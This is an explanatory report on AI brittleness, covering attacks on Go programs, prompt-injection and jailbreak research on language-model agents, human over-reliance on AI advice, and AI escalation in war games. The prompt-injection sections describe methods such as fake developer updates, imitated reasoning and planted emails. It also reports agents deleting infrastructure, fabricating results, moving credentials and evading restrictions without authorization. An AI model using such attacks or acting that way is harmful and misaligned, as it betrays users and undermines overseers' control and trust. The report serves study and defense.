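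The board game Go is a good test of whether fragility disappears as models become more capable, because the best programs have been far stronger than any human for years. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by completely surrounding it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Training it took no more than about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won without playing Go well, and an early version lost to human amateurs.

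To beat the Go program KataGo, the attacker uses a strategy that looks like a beginner's mistake: it lets KataGo surround a small group of stones with a ring of its own, then slowly encircles that ring from outside. KataGo seems not to detect the danger, although a decent club player would, and it plays elsewhere until it can no longer save the ring. Giving KataGo more time helps, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. The strategy is simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

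KataGo had become superhuman mostly by playing against itself, and neither side in those games had any reason to try such an odd plan. Its strength was an average over the positions that good play produces. Like a camera system's average error rate, that was a poor measure of how it would perform in the positions an opponent might look for.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defenses. KataGo's developers had added examples of the ring attack to its training, but a newly trained attacker still won 91% of games against the updated program. The researchers then alternated between training attackers and training the program to resist them, for nine rounds. The final version stopped most of the attacks used in its training, but a new attacker beat it 81% of the time. When the researchers replaced the underlying network with one of a quite different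 design, the attacker won 78% of games. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, so the programs had apparently learned to recognize particular examples of the attack but not its general form.

Go should be an easy case for the defender because the rules never change, the board is fully visible and training games are easy to generate. If retraining on known attacks fails to fix the problem in Go, it is hard to be confident that it will fix similar problems in a gun detector or a drone. However, the attackers had advantages that few real opponents have. They could play an enormous number of practice games against an exact copy of their target, and losing had no consequences for them.

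### What a laboratory success rate leaves out

The most striking figures, such as the 0% robust accuracy of an ordinary model, assume a white-box attacker. This assumption is more realistic for some systems than for others. An army keeps its targeting models secret, although the enemy may recover one from a crashed drone. A commercial camera system is easier to study because anyone can buy one. Many products also build on public models, which an attacker can use for practice. In the outdoor test with an unfamiliar detector, success fell to 40%, which gives some idea of how much incomplete access weakens an attack.

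The limit of 8/255 can also lead researchers to underestimate an attacker, because a model that resists every small change could still fail on a large, obvious one. Researchers chose tiny changes because they are easy to define and leave the correct answer unchanged. But a burglar can wear a conspicuous pattern to fool the model if nobody is watching the screen.

Attacks take money and expertise, and AI may be making the expertise easier to obtain. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether AI agents can break published defenses on their own, given the paper and its code. In its first version, in March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of 51 real implementations. In the final version, later that year, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and the strongest combination of agents broke 37%. The combination broke 87% of simplified versions written as exercises, so messy research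 code was a bigger obstacle than the defenses. Models have since become much better at working with messy code, so agents can probably break more than 37% now.

Laboratory experiments provide the least evidence about attackers' motives. A thief who could design a pattern to defeat a person detector could also cut the power, bribe a guard or enter through a door without a camera, and will usually choose the easiest method. That could change where a model replaces a guard or sentry, because fooling the model may then become the easiest way in.

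## Experiments on language models and agents

Attacking a language model takes no special equipment. Attempts take little effort and are easy to count, so researchers have tested these attacks on a far larger scale than attacks that use printed patterns.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

A language model receives its input as one sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize their inbox. The software around the model combines the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a single text. The model generates a command to open the inbox, and the software runs it and adds the emails to the end of the text. The model then continues from there. If it next generates a command to forward a message, the software runs that too. Some of the emails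 may come from strangers, but the model receives them in the same way as the user's request.

Developers put markers around each part of the text and train the model to give the developer's and user's instructions priority over anything in an email. This priority is learned, and nothing in the model's construction enforces it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never runs the contents. An ordinary language model does not have separate channels for instructions and other text.

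In *jailbreaking*, the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is usually a victim. The terms overlap because some researchers and companies call a user's own attacks "direct" prompt injection and text planted by a third party "indirect" prompt injection.

Jailbreaks still work on recent language models. In *AVISE*, Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) tested nine of these models with 25 conversations in which the user pretends to want help preventing a crime or other harm, and all nine were vulnerable to some degree. A language model graded the answers with 92% accuracy, so small differences between the nine scores mean little.

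### A contest with 1.8 million attacks

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute held a public contest in *red-teaming*, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. In one job, an agent with access to 100 patients' medical records had to avoid revealing one patient's records to another. In another, an agent selling insulin had to stay within a legal price limit.

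The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of those attempts (about 3.4%) made an agent break its rules. The paper's overall rate of 12.7% is higher because it counts sessions, in which a participant could presumably try several times. Every model eventually failed in every kind of task, so the rate by scenario was 100%.

Attacks using planted text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks by the user. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Developers may have put more effort into training models to refuse harmful requests from users than to ignore instructions planted in documents.

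The organizers then picked 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. A single attack per scenario made the agents break their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly every scenario. These attacks were the best ideas of 2,000 people competing for money, so an amateur starting from scratch would do much worse, but anyone can copy an attack text once somebody has found one that works.

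Many attacks also transferred between models, which creates a risk of correlated failure. Attacks that worked on the more robust models usually worked on the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One template, with only the harmful request changed, worked in 58% of scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on models from two other companies.

Several common types of attack exploited the single stream of text. Some participants wrote text that looked like an update to the developer's instructions. Others imitated the model's private reasoning, so that the model seemed to have already considered and approved the request. A third group pretended that a new session had begun under different rules.

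More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack. Letting models reason for longer helped slightly in one case and hardly at all in another.

These results show that a large group can find working attacks without much difficulty. They don't measure how often agents fail in deployment, because the participants got immediate feedback and lost nothing when an attempt failed. The models tested are also more than a year and a half old.

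*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a smaller, ten-day contest in September 2025 that gives some idea of how much layered defenses help. About 98% of the 217 active players solved the introductory task, but only about 34%, or roughly 70 people, solved the final one, which had several layers of defense. Some players probably ran out of time or interest, so the defenses may explain only part of the drop.

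### Defenses against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most developers had reported near-zero attack success rates for their defenses, but they had typically tested them with fixed sets of old attacks or general-purpose methods not adapted to the defense.

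Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense. Their automated attackers generated several texts, scored how close each came to causing the harmful action, kept the best and used them to write better ones. The team also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers. The table shows the automated attackers' results against four defenses against prompt injection.

| Defense | How it is meant to work | Success rate of adapted attacks |
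|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a second model to screen text for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again with a harmless request and looks for repeated actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

A standard set of old attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against it and most of the other defenses. Human attackers succeeded in every case the team examined. When the team directly compared people with automated search on a subset of scenarios, the people collectively broke all of them and the search broke 69%.

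Detectors failed partly because many successful texts didn't look hostile. Some resembled a routine company policy that required deleting a file. A filter strict enough to stop such text would also block a lot of ordinary office mail.

Athalye and colleagues found much the same with image defenses in 2018, and Carlini worked on both studies. But the adapted attacks on language models were unusually strong, because the attackers had plenty of computing power and, in the detector tests, could see the detector's confidence score, which a criminal normally couldn't. The benchmarks also differed between defenses, so PIGuard's 71% isn't proof that it is the best of the four.

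Nasr and colleagues still thought adversarial training was promising if developers generated new attacks throughout training instead of reusing old ones. This approach had given image models real protection, and OpenAI has since tried something similar with language models.

### Developers' results in 2026

OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models and then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI, this made GPT-5.6 highly resistant to GPT-Red. The Hacker News (2026) reports that attacks imitating a model's own reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version. Participants in the 2025 contest had used a similar trick, so this improvement was against a known type of attack.

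In August, OpenAI added more results to GPT-5.6's *system card*, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests. The Sol version failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and an average of 3.77% of indirect ones, while Luna, the fastest version, failed on 2.94% of indirect attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). About 2.9% of indirect attacks therefore still succeeded. The tests may have changed since August, so the improvement over GPT-5.6 is uncertain.

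Using GPT-Red for both training and testing makes the 0.05% figure hard to interpret. As with the Go program KataGo, training against known attacks may leave a model open to new ones. GPT-5.6 may have learned a more general defense, but testing this requires attackers that played no part in its training.

Averages can also hide weak spots. The security company NeuralTrust notes that in the original GPT-5.6 card, Sol had a perfect score for injections arriving through connectors to outside services but only 0.910 for function calls, the commands an agent uses to act.

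Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, gives success rates for single and repeated attempts on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its contests. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. For the older Fable 5, the chance after fifteen attempts was 6.5%. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, whose card Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

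The same card contains much worse results for Fable 5.1. In the coding tests, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. The computer-use tests worked similarly. In the browser tests, Anthropic reused attacks developed against an older Claude model and allowed ten attempts per scenario. "Safeguards" in the table are separate programs that look for planted instructions. In the browser tests, they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

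| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once | Attempts that succeeded, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

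The success rate against the same model ranged from less than 0.1% to 57%, depending on the test. The stronger attacker had trained longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic calls this threat model highly permissive, since a real attacker doesn't usually know the exact task in advance or get 200 attempts without anyone noticing. These limits apply less to a popular coding tool, which an attacker can install and practice on at home.

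With the stronger attacker, the safeguards cut the share of successful attempts by more than three quarters but protected only two more scenarios. They would stop most attackers who try once, but few of those who can try 200 times. Anthropic notes that in products with both a detector and an action classifier, an attack must get past each independently. This is an advantage if the two fail on different inputs, but Nasr and colleagues found texts that fooled both a model and its detector.

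Most of the failures in the coding tests came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which received any request that a classifier flagged as possible hacking. Every successful attack by the stronger attacker went through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. The safeguard against misuse thus weakened the protection against prompt injection. Fable 5.1 may be slightly less robust than the absence of successful attacks suggests, because the classifier could have diverted the most dangerous ones.

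### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

The chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *ρ*)ᵏ, where *ρ* is the success rate of each attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. A defense that stops 99% of attacks may therefore be good enough against a single opportunistic email but not against an attacker who can keep sending them.

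Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. In the first coding test, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, but nine of the 40 scenarios each survived all 200 attempts. If every attempt had had a 9.26% chance of success, the probability of any given scenario surviving would have been less than one in 200 million.

When the chance of success varies between scenarios, using the average rate in the formula gives too high a result. If attacks succeed 2% of the time in half of an agent's tasks and never in the other half, the average rate is still 1%. The formula then gives a 63% chance of breaking a randomly chosen task within 100 attempts, but the actual chance is 43%, and more attempts can never raise it above 50%.

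This effect was large in a computer-use test of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The formula would give a 79% chance of at least one success within eight attempts and practically 100% within 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use test had 14 scenarios, so every attempt probably failed in a few scenarios.

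Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. Someone who learns from each failure has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, so a formula based on the first attempt would give too low a result. An attacker can also concentrate on the weakest task. But failed attempts can leave traces. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need to refine an attack before it works.

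Dependence also matters when an attacker sends one email to a thousand people who use the same agent. If the attack has a 1% success rate and the outcomes are independent, there will be ten victims on average, and nearly always between one and twenty. But if the email works on either everyone's agent or no one's, there could be a 1% chance of a thousand victims and a 99% chance of none. The average is still ten, but the incident could be far worse.

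### Unreliable actions without an attacker

Agents can also act inconsistently when nobody is attacking them. In 2024 Yao, Shinn and colleagues at the software company Sierra published τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests such as returns and exchanges while following a store's rules. A second language model plays the customer. It has the same goal and facts each time, but its wording varies.

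OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on an average try, but it completed fewer than 25% of them in all eight of eight tries. The agent could therefore do many tasks, but not reliably. If every try at every task had the same 61% chance of success, only about 2% of tasks would have been completed all eight times, so the failures were concentrated in the harder tasks, much as successful attacks are concentrated in the weaker scenarios. The test doesn't separate the effect of the customer's wording from the randomness in the agent's output. GPT-4o is also long out of date, and current models are much better at this kind of work.

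Newer models sometimes take actions that users have not authorized, and greater ability may make this problem worse. According to NeuralTrust's summary of the GPT-5.6 card, Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. It deleted infrastructure, made up results and moved credentials without permission. OpenAI attributed this to the model's greater persistence.

When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses, usually to finish what the user had asked for. A single user would rarely see this, but at ten million responses a day, a rate of 0.01% would mean a thousand cases. Monitoring may also miss some cases. Both companies' findings concern unauthorized actions, which may result from a model's goals as much as from fragility. To demonstrate brittleness, a test would have to show that unauthorized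 actions become more common when a harmless detail of the task changes.

### Can anyone fix prompt injection?

David C argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for database attacks, because a language model does not inherently distinguish data from instructions. Filters and training can make attacks harder, but some risk will remain. Anyone who can't tolerate that risk may have to avoid language models for the task. In writing about its Atlas browser the same month, OpenAI said prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved" and compared it to scams and social engineering.

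OpenAI and David C agreed that a complete fix was unlikely, but they differed on what to do about it. OpenAI continued to offer an agent that reads untrusted web pages and relied heavily on finding attacks and training against them. David C put more weight on ordinary software that limits what an agent can do after an attack succeeds.

The results from 2026 support some of OpenAI's optimism. Success rates have fallen sharply for several known types of attack, and with all safeguards on, none of 1,100 attempts in Anthropic's browser test succeeded. A model might also learn a boundary that isn't built in. Models rarely confuse French and English, for example, though nobody builds in a boundary between them. But people do search for prompt injections that work, while nobody is searching through millions of sentences for one that makes a model mistake French for English. Anthropic's results with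 a stronger attacker show that a low success rate can rise quickly.

OpenAI's comparison with scams is also only partly reassuring. Banks accept that somebody will occasionally fool a clerk, and they limit how much one clerk can pay out. But the same text may fool every copy of a model, whereas a story that fools one clerk may not fool the next.

Nasr and colleagues point out that testing can't prove a defense robust. More testing is therefore unlikely to settle the disagreement, at least while the tolerable failure rate is close to zero. Some newer designs, such as CaMeL, are instead meant to prevent untrusted text from controlling an agent's actions even if the text fools a model.

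David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between two programmers. When a model reads text from an outsider, its permissions should drop to the outsider's. Under this rule, Copilot would have lost access to confidential files as soon as it opened the EchoLeak email. It would also have become much less useful, since companies buy such assistants largely to combine incoming mail with internal documents.

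## Human checking and escalation: experiments, war games and accident theory

Many military and security systems rely on a person to stop a model's errors before they do harm. Researchers can measure how often people notice wrong advice, at least in simple tasks. Testing what happens once an error gets through is much harder, so most of the evidence on that comes from accident theory and simulated crises.

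### How often people accept wrong advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a military identification task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had to decide from its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and couldn't see the whole aircraft clearly. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, but the researchers had decided at random whether the advice was right.

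Participants' background in AI made a modest difference to how often they changed their answer after AI advice. The chance was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the pattern also holds for soldiers and guards, a short introductory course could make them trust a system more.

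But these figures count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser that has supposedly passed extensive tests. The experiment therefore shows who defers to AI without showing whether they defer too much.

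Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, focused on wrong advice. In May 2025 they gave the same timed task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analyzed only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

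| | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted for differences between the groups) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

Even the last row understates how persuasive the advice was. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could mislead only participants whose first answer was right. If first answers were about as accurate as practice answers, wrong advice misled about one in three of these participants among the public and about one in nine among the cadets.

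Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which they interpret as *algorithm aversion*, or too little trust in a machine. This figure is probably misleading. It is a share of all rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of them, so taken at face value it would mean that people rejected correct advice about nine times in ten. The count seems to include people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

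The cadets may have done better because of their military training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but they were also volunteers and took the survey three years after the public did. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested. That description had nothing to do with whether the advice was right, though relying on it would be sensible if it were informative. A real system's good test results can mislead its users in the same way if the test conditions were unlike those in which they use it.

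Neither experiment isolates the effect of time pressure. In the nine-country survey, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible.

Automation bias may well be stronger with real systems, which are usually right far more than half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The experiments also didn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, as may have happened before the Minab strike. Older work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, cited in Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), did measure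 them. People who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people with no aid, partly because they missed events that the aid hadn't flagged.

In the hardest rounds of the aircraft task, one of the identifying features was completely hidden, so even a careful participant could not check the advice. People outside the laboratory often face the same problem. Stanislav Petrov could doubt the satellite alarm in 1983 partly because he had other information, but someone who sees only the model's output has little basis for overruling it.

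### Normal accidents and autonomous weapons

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that have both *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling*. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system works, even if they are rare.

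Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, retells it step by step:

1. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps.
2. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed and no water got through. A repair tag covered the light that would have shown this.
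3. The reactor overheated and shut down automatically, but its core still produced heat and the pressure rose.
4. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. Its indicator light failed too.

All of this took 13 seconds. The operators discovered the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes. Each fault was simple, but together they produced a situation the operators could not understand from their instruments.

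Scharre applied Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without a person's approval. The possible damage depends on how dangerous the task is and on how long a fault lasts before someone can stop it. Suppose a faulty weapon attacks a wrong target every ten minutes. If a person must approve each attack and notices the mistake after the first, the weapon makes one wrongful attack. If nobody can intervene for an hour, it makes six, and a hundred weapons with the same fault would make 600.

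Human approval has some value even when it fails to prevent the first error. A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003 despite human approval, but people could stop the battery afterwards. A fully autonomous version might have kept firing at friendly aircraft. Scharre's greatest concern is "mass fratricide", in which many weapons of the same type fire on their own side because they share a flaw or an enemy has found a way to manipulate them.

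Scharre compares this danger to the stock market's "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. The American market regulator concluded that the crash began when a program completed a very large sale in 20 minutes instead of several hours. High-frequency trading programs reacted to the sale, and prices fell rapidly. Other researchers have disputed this account, and in 2015 the Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market. The crash may have involved both an accidental interaction between programs and someone exploiting their predictable behavior.

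Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too fast. More than 1,000 of them tripped on a single day in August 2015. In war, no outside authority can pause the fighting this way. Scharre, writing in Foreign Policy (2018), called the military equivalent of a flash crash a "flash war".

The comparison works best for computer attacks and missile defense, where machines may have to respond within seconds. It works less well for ships and troops, which take hours or days to move, so leaders have time to talk. But the consequences of a military error, such as a mistaken missile strike, are harder to undo than those of the 2010 crash, after which exchanges canceled many of the most extreme trades.

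### Can careful organizations prevent such accidents?

A rival school holds that some organizations can manage dangerous technology safely for long periods. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) says these *high-reliability organizations* learn from small failures, defer to people with expertise, and can shift authority between headquarters and the people on the spot. The ability to shift authority answers one of Perrow's main arguments, that no organization can satisfy both tight coupling, which requires central control, and complexity, which requires local judgment. The usual military examples are the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines, which have excellent safety records.

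These records show that complex systems don't have to fail often, but they don't refute Perrow, because they can't show that an accident will never happen. Normal accident theory is hard to test because it gives no accident rate, and its supporters can always attribute a long safe period to luck.

The Navy's success may also be hard to repeat with AI. Its crews operate their reactors every day and can learn how the equipment behaves, but an air-defense crew may have no experience of a real attack when it has to decide whether to fire. If developers replace a model every few months, some of what its users have learned about its mistakes may no longer apply.

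Ding argues that both theories start too late, because many of the decisions that make software safe or dangerous are made before anyone uses it. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's computer had been running for so long that a timing error made its tracking inaccurate. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer so long without restarting it.

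The cause was therefore well understood, and a better safety culture in the battery would not have removed it. Ding recommends involving soldiers from the start of software development, when changes are still easy to make. This should also help with learned models, since soldiers can point out conditions missing from the training data. It is less useful against an attacker who looks for failures that neither soldiers nor developers anticipated.

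### Three routes from an error to a wider conflict

A policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, describes how failures in AI could make a crisis between the United States and China worse. It distinguishes three routes:

- **Accidental escalation:** A military operation has effects that nobody intended. This could happen if a country uses AI in an attack, or interferes with an enemy's AI, and the resulting failures spread. For example, an attack on a supply network might also disable a system that warns of missile launches.
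- **Inadvertent escalation:** Leaders act on bad information from an AI system that is insecure, poorly trained or unsuited to the question. They might mobilize troops because a model has mistaken an exercise for preparations for an invasion, and the other side might then mobilize in response.
- **Deliberate escalation:** A country discovers that someone has compromised one of its AI systems and no longer knows whether it can rely on its forces. If war already seems close, its leaders may decide to attack first.

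Suspicion that an enemy has tampered with a model could be enough to prompt deliberate escalation, even if the model has produced no wrong output. A low measured error rate would do little to dispel that suspicion. Adversarial vulnerability can therefore be dangerous in a crisis even if nobody exploits it.

CSET recommends using AI for narrow questions and leaving others, such as what an adversary intends, to people. Its brief explains how escalation could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is, which would depend heavily on which tasks armed forces give to AI.

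### Why armed forces might avoid unreliable systems

Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, thinks many warnings about AI and nuclear war assume that governments will act against their own interests. Militaries want weapons that work, and leaders want to keep control over escalation. A country has little reason to let an unreliable model decide whether it is under nuclear attack. The danger would be considerable because developers would have to train the model on simulated attacks, since there is no large set of real ones.

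Horowitz also argues that AI could make a crisis safer. If software recognized a missile launch sooner, leaders would have more time to consider whether the warning was false.

Horowitz thinks that how much risk a country accepts depends mainly on its confidence in its *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country whose missile submarines would survive can wait and check a warning, while one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first few minutes may be more willing to automate. Horowitz suggests that this could explain why Russia has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons than the United States, and why North Korea or Pakistan might be tempted. Authoritarian governments may also want to automate because they often distrust their own soldiers.

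This is a plausible account of governments' motives, but Horowitz acknowledges there isn't yet enough evidence to test it. AI could also weaken the confidence that is supposed to keep governments cautious. If a country believes an enemy's drones and sensors can track its mobile missiles, it may feel pressure to strike first or to automate its response, even if the tracking works poorly.

A military may want a system to work and still leave known faults unfixed. According to a Pentagon advisory panel quoted by Scharre, the Patriot's system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises before 2003. The advisers were puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Ding recounts that an Army engineering psychologist tested an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army put the controls into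 service anyway because it had already spent so much money on them.

Horowitz's argument is therefore strongest for nuclear launch decisions, where the consequences of an error are extreme and governments have publicly promised to keep humans in control. It is much less reassuring about conventional targeting, where commanders may accept a higher error rate for speed. Horowitz thinks the risk is greatest when people are enthusiastic enough about a model to deploy it before solving its reliability problems.

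### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, in war games. In each game, eight fictional nations, all run by the same model, chose diplomatic and military actions over two simulated weeks. The models tended to escalate, sometimes even when the scenario began without a conflict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

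*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compared models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on many choices, but the models tended to be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. The models also simulated different kinds of people poorly, since describing the players as pacifists or highly aggressive made little difference.

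*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides simultaneously announced what they intended to do and chose what they would actually do. They had 30 options, from surrender to full-scale nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of games, and at least one side threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76%. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated in response to nuclear threats only 25% of the time.

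In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four against the other models, but in games with one it was far more aggressive and won six of eight. A developer who had tested it only without deadlines might have concluded that it was safely cautious. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

Payne also built accidents into the game. Occasionally the software replaced a model's move with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintended. Full-scale nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower but still extreme level of escalation, and an accident raised it to full-scale nuclear war. This shows how a small error can become catastrophic when both sides are already close to maximum escalation. Payne set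 the probability of accidents, so the results don't indicate how likely they are in reality. An average game had about 31 moves, so even a small chance of an accident per move produced at least one accident in 86% of games.

### Does a model give the same advice twice?

A commander who asks a model for advice will usually see only one of the many answers it could have given. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) repeatedly asked five models what to do in the same crisis and measured how much their free-form recommendations differed in meaning.

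Each of the five models gave inconsistent answers, and the differences went far beyond wording. GPT-4 was the least consistent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. Answers varied less when the researchers asked for a response to a specific incident, perhaps because there were fewer sensible options.

The models ran with their default level of randomness, so some variation was inevitable. But rewording the question without changing its meaning also changed the recommendations, even with the randomness set to zero, which is closer to brittleness. Inconsistent answers aren't necessarily wrong, since two experienced officers might also disagree about a difficult crisis. Asking a model several times could at least reveal that its first answer was only one possibility.

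This inconsistency also makes the war games harder to interpret. In Payne's tournament, each pair of different models played only six games, spread across scenarios. A second tournament with the same models could produce noticeably different results.

### What simulated choices reveal about real commanders

All the models in the 2024 studies are long out of date, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced the three that Payne tested. Newer models may be more restrained or more consistent, but greater capability alone doesn't guarantee either. The older results are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how current models behave.

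The games also encouraged aggression in ways that a real crisis might not. Payne had the models play leaders, some with a reputation for taking risks, and in some scenarios told them that an opportunity might not come again. Every game had a winner, so a model that used a nuclear weapon may simply have been playing to win, and a model trained on Cold War writing about strategy would have been exposed to many examples of such reasoning. Payne suggests that models may also lack the fear that restrained leaders during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis.

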